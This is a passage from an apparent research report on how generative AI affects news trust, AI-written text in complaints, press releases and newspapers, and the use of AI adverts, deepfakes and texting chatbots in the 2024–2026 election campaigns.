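Generative AI could also affect publishers by making people less sure which pictures are real. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. They gave a picture quiz to 17,199 readers, 94 per cent of them subscribers, in February and March 2025. Half tried to spot AI-generated images in three pairs of pictures and got only 28 per cent of the answers right. The other half saw real pictures and had to say which countries they came from.

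The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered trust in the media, including the newspaper itself, by about 0.05 standard deviations (0.1 in the 2025 version of the paper). Yet among about 6,000 readers whose browsing the researchers could follow, it raised daily visits to the newspaper by 2.5 per cent over the next three days and by about 1.5 per cent over two weeks. After five months, roughly 3 per cent of the AI group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

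The researchers explain this by comparing the newspaper with its alternatives. Suppose a reader expects 5 in 100 newspaper stories and 20 in 100 social media stories to be false, and the quiz raises those estimates to 7 and 40. The reader trusts both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 15 stories in 100 to 33. A publisher with a weaker reputation might lose as much trust without gaining readers. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants in the comparison group rated their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at 2.91, the tabloid *Bild* at 0.82 and TikTok at 0.26.

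Visits rose among the newspaper's heavy readers but not among its light readers, so the quiz mostly strengthened an existing habit. The trial did not track visits to other outlets, so it can't show whether the newspaper took readers from its rivals. Campante and colleagues estimate that higher retention would bring in €456,000 a year, but the gain in retention could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. One of them also works for the newspaper.

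It is also unclear how long the concern about misinformation lasted. A survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no difference between the two quiz groups. The quiz may have worked partly by showing that the newspaper understood AI fakes, rather than by making readers worry about them. A larger trial could help separate these explanations. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante, 2025) is a registered plan to give some of 150,000 subscribers an article on spotting fake videos, with a comparison group that gets no email. The AEA RCT Registry now lists the trial as completed.

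AI images barely changed newsletter demand in the experiment by Adena and colleagues, so readers may respond more to learning how good AI fakes are than to seeing an AI image.

### How field effects compare with survey effects

The covert chatbot trial allows the most direct comparison, because the researchers measured both effects on the same scale and in people from the same pool. The hidden instruction had about 9 per cent of the effect of the open conversation. This is close to experts' median guess that a video advert would keep 14 per cent of its survey effect on YouTube. But the two chatbot messages also differed in length and directness, so neither figure gives a general rule for converting survey results into real effects.

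The creators' effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations were three to six times as large as the covert chatbot's. They were smaller than the open conversation's 0.36, but the researchers measured that effect immediately after the conversation. If it faded as GPT-4o's did in earlier experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, similar to the creators' effects. The creators needed 55 to 75 videos and the chatbot only one conversation, but an influencer's loyal followers spend that much time watching anyway.

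AI's advantage over people was also smaller in adverts than in conversation. In text debates it was 1.6 to 2.7 times as persuasive as humans, but AI advertising images on Taboola only matched human ones on average, and AI improved the shopping site's notifications by a few per cent. In the planning dispute described earlier, the residents' group's share of influence fell from 8.7 to 4.6 per cent when the company used a model that doubled the effect of each of its contacts. If the model had increased that effect by 6.7 per cent, the gain Meta got from post-training, the group would have kept 8.2 per cent. An increase of 45 per cent, the advantage of the best message in the 50-version test, would have left the group with 6.2 per cent, but the company would need a large enough audience to find that message.

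## Measured use of AI writing by companies, citizens and newspapers

Field experiments cover only the companies and volunteers that take part. To find out who else writes with AI, researchers estimate the AI-written share of large collections of published text, such as press releases, complaints and newspaper articles.

### Estimating the share from word frequencies

Detection software can misjudge any single document. One common method avoids this problem by estimating how much of a whole collection AI wrote, without deciding which parts. It works because models use some words more often than people do. Suppose "crucial" appears in 2 per cent of sentences written by people, 10 per cent of those written by a model and 4 per cent of those in a new collection. If the model wrote a fraction α of the collection's sentences, "crucial" should appear in 2(1 − α) + 10α per cent of them. That equals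 4 when α is 0.25, so the best estimate is that the model wrote a quarter of the sentences.

Real estimates combine many words. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) sets out the steps. Researchers first count how often each word *t* occurs in sentences known to be human (*p*ₜ) and in sentences known to be AI-written (*q*ₜ). The probability of a sentence *x* under the human distribution multiplies *p*ₜ for every word the sentence contains by 1 − *p*ₜ for every word it lacks:

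*P*(*x*) = ∏ *p*ₜ (words in *x*) × ∏ (1 − *p*ₜ) (words not in *x*)

*Q*(*x*) is the same product with *q*ₜ. Each sentence in the new collection then has the probability (1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*), and the estimate is the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising

Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*ᵢ) + α*Q*(*x*ᵢ)].

If "crucial" and "pivotal" each appear in 1 per cent of human sentences and 5 per cent of AI ones, a sentence with both words counts as 25 times as likely in AI text as in human text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) uses only adjectives, because they gave more stable results than other kinds of word.

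The estimate goes wrong when people or models stop writing like the reference texts. If people pick up AI phrasing and use "crucial" in 3 per cent of their own sentences, the true AI share in the example is about 14 per cent, not 25. If a newer model uses the word in only 6 per cent of sentences, the true share is 50 per cent. Editing out the words a model overuses also hides AI use. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) argues that gradual changes in human style should not raise the estimate much unless they resemble AI style across the whole vocabulary. People who imitate chatbots could still raise it.

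The method has done well on large collections. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) cites tests with errors below 3.5 per cent, in which AI proofreading raised the estimate only slightly. The method did worse in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants that tested it on one text at a time. The average estimate was 14.9 per cent for human texts and 88.8 per cent for AI texts. Short texts give noisy estimates, and because an estimate can't go below zero, the noise raises the average for human texts.

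Comparisons of AI use between groups of writers need particular care. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) shows that the estimated AI use of a group of scientists shifts when the human-written reference texts come from other countries and fields. A group that has always written in an unusual style can therefore look like a heavy user of AI.

### Companies, consumers and the United Nations

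*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to four kinds of text from January 2022 to September 2024. One kind was complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a regulator that forwards them to banks, lenders and credit reporting companies.

| Kind of text | Number of documents | AI-written share by late 2024 |
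|---|---|---|
| Corporate press releases | 537,413 | Up to 24% |
| Consumer complaints | 687,241 | About 18% |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | About 14% |
| Job postings | 304.3 million | Just under 10% at small firms |

Most of the growth happened quickly. According to Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, the overall share of AI writing rose from 1.5 to 15 per cent in the nine months after ChatGPT's release.

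Small and young firms used AI in job postings more than large and old ones. The estimated share of complaints written with AI was 19.9 per cent in areas with fewer graduates and 17.4 per cent in areas with more. Both patterns fit the idea that people who find writing hardest, or can't pay someone to do it, have most reason to use a model. But the education gap is small, and in the researchers' own tests the estimates were about 2 to 3 points too high. An error of the same size in both kinds of area wouldn't change the gap, but people in the two may write differently, which could make the errors differ.

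Using AI did not necessarily help the writer. Liang and colleagues mention research in which AI-drafted job posts led to fewer hires.

### Has use kept growing?

In these data, growth in AI writing levelled off during 2024. Either most people who wanted the tools already had them, or newer models and more careful users had made AI writing harder to detect. Later studies suggest that it has kept spreading, though they cover different texts.

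*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) counted em dashes in press releases from members of the US Congress. Models use em dashes often and usually put no spaces around them, while the Associated Press style common in press offices requires spaces. The frequency of unspaced dashes was stable for four years, then more than doubled in 2025. The share of releases with at least one rose from about 13 to 24.8 per cent, and three-quarters of the 262 offices with enough releases to compare used them more than before. These counts can't show how much of the text AI wrote, and the results failed one of the study's pre-specified checks. Still, a few new press secretaries are unlikely to explain a change across so many offices.

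Two studies of the wider web used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI writing in 10 per cent of English-language pages collected in July 2026. Many of the pages collected were older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release, the share was over a third.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of all pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The estimate covers all languages and corrects for the detectors' errors. The difference between 10 and 24 per cent, from nearly the same month of the same archive, shows how much these figures depend on definitions and corrections. Both studies found that growth continued after 2024. Visokay and colleagues estimate that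 the share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

They also studied where AI text appears, which bears more directly on influence. They ranked websites by how many other sites link to them and how well connected those sites are. On the most central sites, such as the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, 11.6 per cent of pages contained AI text. On the least connected, such as those of a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor, 27.5 per cent did. The two least connected groups of sites accounted for 79 per cent of the growth in AI text, although they also hold about 70 per cent of all pages. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but much of the new AI text seems to be on sites that few people visit.

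### Newspapers and their guest writers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on each of 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent of them as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing.

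Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, the company that sells the detector, so outside checks matter. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT, which suggests that it rarely mislabels human writing. In a sample of 1,000 articles, a rival detector agreed with 98 per cent of Pangram's human labels but only 78 per cent of its AI labels. The two programs may differ in how they label articles that mix human and AI writing.

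Small papers used AI more than large ones. Pangram flagged 9.3 per cent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger papers. Use also varied by owner. AI was involved in 81 per cent of weather articles at Advance Publications, but in under 1 per cent of all articles at Hearst's papers. The rate was 31 per cent for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish. The share of flagged articles doesn't show whether a small newsroom is using AI to publish articles it could not otherwise afford or to replace reporters.

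The extra articles may also be less reliable. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found invented or wrong claims in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. AI use may not explain the whole gap, because newspapers that use it heavily may also have fewer editors. In a separate sample of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, only 7 disclosed that AI had helped to write them. Few newspapers therefore face the disclosure penalty measured in earlier experiments.

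In the summer of 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion articles and 0.7 per cent of news articles at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Most writers of the flagged opinion articles were occasional contributors, including politicians, executives and scientists, while the papers' veteran columnists hardly used AI. In August 2026, according to a Washington Post report cited in *IdeaLens* (2026), the Wall Street Journal defended a billionaire's use of AI to write an opinion article.

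A senator or chief executive could already get an article into a national newspaper, and could usually pay someone to write it. AI saves them time or a ghostwriter's fee, but the newspaper still supplies the readers and the prestige. AI could help a less wealthy expert more, provided an editor would publish that person. Russell and colleagues did not study rejected submissions, so they could not determine whether AI has changed who gets published.

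AI text can also enter the news through sources. One article in the Calexico Chronicle looked human-written except for a quotation about a school grant, which seems to have come from a model. The reporter probably received it ready-made. An organisation that supplies quotations like this gets its wording into print under a reporter's name, and a count of AI-written articles will not include it.

### Do complaints written with AI win more often?

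Complaints are one of the few kinds of writing for which researchers can see both the text and its outcome. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints to the CFPB from March 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if a detector put the probability at 99 per cent or higher. By March 2024, 9.8 per cent met that standard.

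Companies gave relief, meaning money or another remedy such as correcting a credit report, in 49.3 per cent of AI-written complaints and 39.9 per cent of human ones, a gap of 9.4 points. The gap has varied between versions of this research. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives early figures of 56 and 37 per cent, a gap of 19 points, while the version described earlier had a gap of 6.5 points. The raw gap probably depends a good deal on which complaints the researchers include.

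To allow for differences between people who choose to use AI and people who don't, Shin and colleagues used two features of the complainant's neighbourhood, which were how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. These features affect how likely people are to use AI but should not otherwise affect how a company responds, and neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. Shin and colleagues estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2 points. They also found that AI users would have done slightly worse than others without it, which would mean AI helped to offset a disadvantage.

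The margin of error seems too small for evidence of this kind. If 4 per cent of complainants use AI in areas where a tenth of residents speak another language at home, the paper's estimates imply a rate of about 4.5 per cent in areas where half do. If AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, relief rates in the two kinds of area would differ by only about 0.03 points. With 244,407 complaints in this part of the analysis, only a difference more than ten times as large would show up reliably. Most of the estimate's precision must therefore come from comparing AI users with other people who made similar complaints, and those people may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

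One possible difference is which company received the complaint. The researchers controlled for the product, the type of problem, the state and the meaning of the text, but they do not list the company among their controls. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) reports that some companies pay much more often than others.

Professional help could also explain why AI-written complaints win more often. Some businesses charge customers to get bad entries removed from their credit reports, including accurate ones, and send large numbers of complaints from templates. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on the fraud blog FrankonFraud, reports that 45.8 per cent of template complaints ended in non-monetary relief, compared with 20.6 per cent of complaints in general. If these businesses took up chatbots early, AI complaints would win more often partly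 because professionals knew what to ask for. A later FrankonFraud analysis, *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (2026), found that 204 letters account for nearly a quarter of all the complaint texts the CFPB has ever published. It also describes software that reworded one letter 9,000 ways, and chatbot replies that senders had pasted in whole. The AI-written share of complaints is therefore an unreliable measure of how many ordinary citizens use AI.

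Shin and colleagues also ran three experiments with 1,010 people, which provide stronger evidence of a causal effect. Participants read real complaints, or versions that ChatGPT had edited without changing the facts, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. Editing raised the rating by 0.31 points in the first experiment and 0.32 in the second, whose participants had worked in finance. When the edited and original versions were equally long, the gain was 0.17. In a pilot study, complaints that had won money in real life scored 0.53 points higher than those that had not, so the gains from editing were between a third and three-fifths of that difference. However, the participants were not spending an employer's money, and a company with thousands of complaints to answer may read them less carefully.

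An individual with a good case but poor English probably benefited from AI in 2023 and early 2024, when most other complainants still wrote their own letters. Conditions have since changed. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 1.7 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. It links the increase to language models and AI agents, which it says let "bad actors" flood the system. In June 2026 the CFPB also named credit repair firms and social media influencers who encourage followers to complain among the causes. The CFPB has not estimated how much of the rise is due to AI.

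Companies responded differently to the surge in complaints. ProPublica (2026) examined the three big American credit reporting companies and found that Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent of complaints in the customer's favour in 2024 but less than 1 per cent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's mostly held up. If poor or fraudulent complaints were the only cause, Equifax's rate should have fallen too. But Equifax had signed a binding agreement with the CFPB to improve how it handles disputes in January 2025, just before the new administration cut back the agency's enforcement. The threat of punishment seems to have mattered far more than how well people wrote. Even the 9.4-point gap between AI and human complaints is only about half the size of Experian's fall.

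The total amount of relief still grew. According to the CFPB, the three companies closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, an increase of about 60 per cent. Complaints to the agency about all companies rose by 108 per cent, so the average complaint probably achieved less. The comparison is rough because the companies had been using different definitions of relief.

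The agency has also made complaining harder. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports changes announced on 24 June 2026. People who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and they see a notice to dispute errors with the credit reporting company first. The credit reporting industry had lobbied for such changes, and the surge in complaints gave it a useful argument. The extra steps also apply to people who write a single honest complaint themselves.

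### Public relations agencies and their clients

The evidence on press releases shows how many people use AI to write them, but there is no similar record of results. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) is based on a survey of nearly 1,000 people. Meltwater and the agency We. Communications surveyed more than 1,100 people and found that over 90 per cent of public relations teams used generative AI in their work, though only 13 per cent called it highly integrated (Meltwater, 2026). PR Newswire sells press release distribution and Meltwater sells media-monitoring software, so both have an interest in portraying the profession as busy and keen on new tools.

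These surveys can be right even though Liang and colleagues attributed at most 24 per cent of press release text to AI. The surveys count anyone who writes with a chatbot as a user, whether they ask it for one draft a month or use it for everything. They are also more recent.

Who keeps the savings depends on how the agency charges. Suppose an agency bills $150 an hour and spends ten hours on a press release, four writing it and six persuading reporters to cover it. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the client pays $1,050 instead of $1,500, and the agency loses $450 unless it finds more work. If the agency charges a fixed monthly fee, it keeps the savings, at least until the client renegotiates. If the client writes the release with a chatbot and hires the agency only to contact reporters, the agency earns $900.

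There appear to be no public figures on how much writing clients have taken back from agencies, or how much fees have fallen as a result. The nearest evidence is a survey of nearly 600 professionals in the United States and Britain by Cision (2026), another company that sells software to the industry. In it, 58 per cent of teams reported pressure on resources, and agency teams felt it more than in-house ones. One reason could be that clients are doing their own writing, but smaller marketing budgets or a shortage of journalists to pitch to could also explain it. On this evidence, clients have probably gained more from cheap writing than agencies have, because clients can threaten to do the work themselves, though agencies with good contacts should lose least.

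Neither a client nor its competitors necessarily gain influence, since more than 90 per cent of teams already use generative AI and both save money. A client could still get ahead by sending more releases, particularly if chatbots use them as sources, but its competitors can do the same.

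## Election campaigns from 2024 to 2026

Elections provide a measure of persuasion that press releases don't, because votes are counted. But AI's effect on the count is hard to isolate, since the count reflects the whole campaign and everything else on voters' minds, and AI has been a small part of that.

### The fakes that people expected in 2024

The 2024 US presidential election was the first since AI generators became widely available to the public. According to PolitiFact, experts warned of deepfakes, realistic video or audio of people doing or saying things they never did. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, and many of these laws required disclaimers on synthetic media published close to an election.

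The Social Science Research Council mentions a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in a primary, and Russian attempts to interfere using AI. It concludes that many of the threats from AI never appeared in large volumes, and that AI did not change the outcome of any US election. In Europe, the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected elections, according to VICE (2024).

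These conclusions rest on small collections of examples. Brookings reports that a few months before the presidential election, its own database and three others each held fewer than 100 items. A team at Purdue University, which also counted posts by ordinary users, had just under 500, some from as early as 2017. All of these databases depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved. A deepfake that reaches millions will usually attract a fact-checker, so researchers would probably have noticed if there had been many successful ones. They could easily have missed AI-written text or a synthetic background in an advert.

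American campaigns also used little AI in 2024 and hid some of what they used. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) draws on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns. Only a handful of candidates were using the companies' tools, and three companies said campaigns would buy only if the public never found out. The campaigns' polls had shown that voters were nervous about AI. The 2024 election is therefore weak evidence of what happens when campaigns use AI heavily.

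Simon and Altay argue that people overestimated the effects of AI for reasons that would apply even if campaigns had used more of it. Anyone who wanted political falsehoods could already find more than they had time to read, so a larger supply changes little. Votes also depend mostly on party loyalty, the economy and other things that campaign messages rarely change. This argument is strongest for fake videos and posts, which compete for attention with everything else on a screen. It is weaker for conversations with chatbots, which moved opinion by several points in later experiments, though only among people who had agreed to talk.

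### Obvious and hidden uses

In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp and colleagues found that campaigns often used AI for purposes other than deception, contrary to what warnings about deepfakes had assumed. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan they spoke to people who counter propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed people who produce it, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers. They classify uses of AI by whether the audience can tell that AI was involved and whether the message promotes or attacks someone. The examples in this table come from other sources or are hypothetical.

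| | Promotes someone | Attacks someone |
|---|---|---|
| AI use is obvious | A dead president endorses living candidates | A senator dances with a politician from the other party |
| AI use is hidden | Automated accounts pose as a candidate's fans | A fake recording of an opponent passes as real |

The Indonesian political party Golkar released an AI-generated video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates (NPR, 2024). Viewers knew that he was dead, so the party could use his voice without pretending that the recording was real. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency soon afterwards, but he was a famous former general and the video may have made no difference.

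The Indian consultants and influencers often made their use of AI plain because this reduced their legal and reputational risks. A consultant who passes off a fake speech as real could face prosecution and lose clients, whereas an obvious parody is easier to defend. They could try to persuade people without deceiving them, and AI still helped them turn one message into several languages and formats. However, the study relied on interviews, and people who make deceptive material have good reason to describe it as something else. The study also did not measure whether the material changed votes.

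### Counting AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI much more openly in the 2026 midterm elections. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of adverts that campaigns or other groups had made or altered with AI. It updated the count in September and October.

| Date | Adverts | Spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
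|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The October figures come from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), which also reports that the adverts ran in 34 states and that Democrats paid for 12 per cent of them. After the vote, Deck (2026) reported a higher total from the journalism institute Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

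Deck also puts the Republican share of the adverts at 90 per cent, but that figure more likely refers to spending. For the share of adverts to rise from 81 to 90 per cent, Republican groups would have had to release about 200 more AI adverts in the last three weeks while nobody else released any. Their share of spending was already 88 per cent in October, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

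To find the adverts, the Wesleyan researchers followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and had staff look for deepfakes and other images that seemed synthetic. They added spending estimates from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. This method finds obvious uses, such as an advert in the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. The method misses many others. Rogelberg notes that AI can replace ordinary stock footage, such as a handshake, and an AI-written script leaves no visible trace.

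The true total is therefore higher, but the growth between counts may be exaggerated. In May, Wesleyan's staff had only just started checking adverts themselves, so some of the later increase probably came from a more thorough search. The growth since 2024, when the group found less than $50,000 of spending on AI adverts, may also be exaggerated, because campaigns were then trying harder to hide their use of AI. Still, 20 of the first 33 adverts had appeared since the start of April 2026, and better searching cannot explain most of a rise from almost nothing to $137 million.

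Travis Ridout, one of the group's directors, told Rogelberg that Republicans used AI more because their party views it more favourably. In polls, Republicans do view AI more favourably than Democrats, but the gaps seem too small to explain why they paid for nearly seven times as many of the adverts. In a survey from May 2026 cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 27 per cent of Republicans and 42 per cent of Democrats thought AI was mostly bad. Among campaign consultants, 68 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats thought it ethical to make a whole advert with AI if the campaign disclosed this.

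The counting method could explain some of the difference. Reporters write about outlandish attack adverts, which are also the easiest to recognise as synthetic, so a Democratic advert with a synthetic street scene is less likely to be counted. Republicans also relied more on outside groups, which can advertise without using the candidate's name. These groups have less reputation to lose than a candidate, and voters may blame them rather than the candidate for a tasteless advert.

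### What the money bought

The $137 million averages about $620,000 per advert. Most of it paid for airtime, which AI did not make cheaper. Suppose an advert costs $30,000 to produce conventionally and $1,000 with AI. A sponsor with $620,000 could use the savings to buy about 5 per cent more airtime. A local candidate with $40,000 in total could spend $39,000 on airtime instead of $10,000, but would still have far less of it than the large sponsor.

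Even $137 million is small by the standards of American campaigns. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), advertising in Senate races alone cost $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October. Spending in support of Republicans was 36 per cent higher than spending in support of Democrats, but Republicans had only 20 per cent more adverts on broadcast television. Ridout attributes the difference to Republicans' reliance on outside groups, which pay more for each advert. US law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest rates shortly before an election. The comparison is rough, since the money also paid for cable and online adverts, but the price of airtime seems to have mattered more than any saving on production.

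AI can also help a campaign react quickly. NBC News' *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries* quotes a source who thinks a campaign's use of AI depends less on its size than on whether its advertising agency has thin profit margins or a tight deadline. An agency that charges a fixed fee for an advert can keep what it saves by using AI. The candidate then gets the advert sooner but has no extra money for airtime.

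### Why most of the adverts had no label

Only 27 per cent of the adverts in the October count had an AI disclaimer. The real proportion may be lower, because Wesleyan searched for disclaimers and so was more likely to find labelled adverts. In September, adverts without a disclaimer also cost more on average, making up 69 per cent of the adverts but 78 per cent of the spending.

No federal rule requires political adverts to disclose AI. Greenwood counts 30 states that require some kind of disclaimer. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) attribute many of the missing labels to this patchwork of laws. According to FiftyPlusOne, many of the state laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and most cover only adverts that show a candidate doing or saying something that did not happen. Some also require an intention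 to harm a candidate. A candidate in California can therefore publish an unlabelled AI video of himself as a superhero, as long as he does not mean to deceive voters or damage an opponent.

Campaigns, including honest ones, also have a reason to avoid AI labels where the law allows it. When researchers at the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos, viewers paid closer attention but trusted the content less. In a separate survey by the foundation, described by Greenwood, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 per cent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use an AI copy of its own candidate's voice. People may be more forgiving of an advert they enjoy than their survey answers suggest.

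### Chatbots that text voters

In 2026, some campaigns used AI to converse with voters by text. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The chatbot records what people care about and in some cases tries to change their minds. Deseret News (2026) had already reported in May that chatbots were texting candidates' talking points to voters.

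Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging the Republican congressman Riley Moore in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, was one of the candidates who used chatbots to reach voters. Parsi told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people did not want. He called using chatbots probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He went ahead because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them, and a chatbot could reach more of them than his staff and volunteers could.

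These systems attract campaigns mainly because of the number of conversations they can hold, which CBS News puts at thousands a day. At 14 minutes each, the length in the contest between AI and human canvassers, 2,000 conversations would take one person nearly 470 hours. Staff who text several voters at once would be faster, but a challenger with ten volunteers still could not keep up.

A shortage of people to talk to voters limited small campaigns, so text canvassing by AI should help them more than cheaper adverts do. At the 1 per cent reply rate and 10-point effect assumed earlier for a trial of AI texting, a campaign that contacts 200,000 voters would get 2,000 replies and gain about 200 votes, enough to decide a very close race but not one in a safe seat. The incumbent can buy the same service, and a richer party can combine it with better data on whom to text. Voters may also think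 less of a campaign that contacts them with a chatbot, as the outreach experiments in the US and Britain found.

Parsi's campaign could also have learned something about local people's worries from thousands of conversations, without paying for an expensive poll. But people who answer a politician's text are not typical voters, so a campaign that treats their replies as a poll could misjudge what other voters think.

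### Challengers, incumbents and money

To test whether AI favours newcomers, researchers would need to know how many incumbents and challengers used it and how much money each had. No such count appears to have been published. The Wesleyan figures on adverts and the surveys of consultants both give breakdowns by party. Greenwood reports that 83 per cent of political professionals used AI for work at least weekly in 2026, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. With so many users, access to AI tools can hardly have given most campaigns an advantage over their opponents.

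Challengers and incumbents' allies have both used AI. In January 2026 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, published an AI video of Senator John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic Senate candidate. Paxton was challenging Cornyn for the Republican nomination and won it in May, but he was already well known, having held statewide office for more than a decade. In Ohio, a Republican group that supported the incumbent, Jon Husted, paid for an advert in which a synthetic Sherrod Brown, the Democratic challenger, refuses to leave a birthday party (Shuham, 2026, *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*).

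Well-funded organisations were also enthusiastic users. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee was using AI to make adverts, analyse data and find new small donors. By April, it had made more than half a dozen AI adverts against Democrats. Finding donors may be the most valuable of these uses, because the money can buy airtime, which AI does not provide. However, it works best for organisations that already have a lot of data.

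The Wesleyan count probably makes AI look more like a tool of the rich than it is, because it covers paid advertising and leaves out the free videos that small campaigns and their supporters post online. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, became nationally known partly through such videos. FiftyPlusOne reports that fans made many of them and that Pratt shared some on his own accounts. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) mentions one in which he appears as Batman.

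Pratt's videos reached a wide audience without airtime, which few challengers can manage, but he lost. Much of a national online audience lives outside Los Angeles and could not vote for him. FiftyPlusOne suspects that the videos appealed mainly to influencers who already liked him, and that such attention helps more with raising money and gaining followers than with winning a city election. Steve Hilton, who appeared as a gladiator in an AI advert during his campaign for governor of California, also lost. Both were Republicans in places that usually elect Democrats, so their defeats are weak evidence about whether AI videos win votes.

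Two elections abroad better show what a newcomer can and cannot gain from AI. In Japan, the AI engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered voters' questions on a livestream. In May 2025 he founded a party called Team Mirai, which won one seat in the upper house that July and 11 in the lower house in February 2026. AI let a tiny organisation answer far more questions than its staff could have handled, and gave the party an identity that attracted news coverage. Team Mirai also differed from its rivals on policy, notably by declining to promise a cut in consumption tax, and some voters may have chosen it for that.

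Japan's electoral system also helped. It allocates some seats in proportion to votes, so a party with a few per cent of the vote can enter parliament. An American challenger who used AI equally well and rose from 2 to 7 per cent would still lose the election.

In Hungary, the heavy user of AI was the governing party, Fidesz, which had been in power since 2010. Before the April 2026 election, Fidesz and its allies published AI-generated videos attacking Péter Magyar, who had entered opposition politics only two years earlier. One video, from Fidesz's Budapest branch, shows a little girl waiting for her father, who is then executed in a war. Fidesz was adding AI to advantages it already had, including more money and friendlier media, but Magyar's party won. Voters' frustration with the economy and corruption is a more obvious explanation for that result than anything about AI.

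### Talarico's victory in Texas

The Texas Senate race became the best-known case of AI attack adverts. After defeating Cornyn, Paxton faced James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator and former teacher. In June, *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reported on AI adverts from a conservative nonprofit group. FiftyPlusOne describes a Citizens for Sanity advert in which a synthetic Talarico wears a dress and sings in praise of gender transitions for minors. In a later advert from Paxton's campaign, a synthetic Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico replied that his opponents were lying and that he had tried to outlaw such deepfakes.

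Talarico won by 12 percentage points, becoming the first Democrat Texas had elected to the Senate in 38 years. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, calls him one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in adverts and had much left to try.

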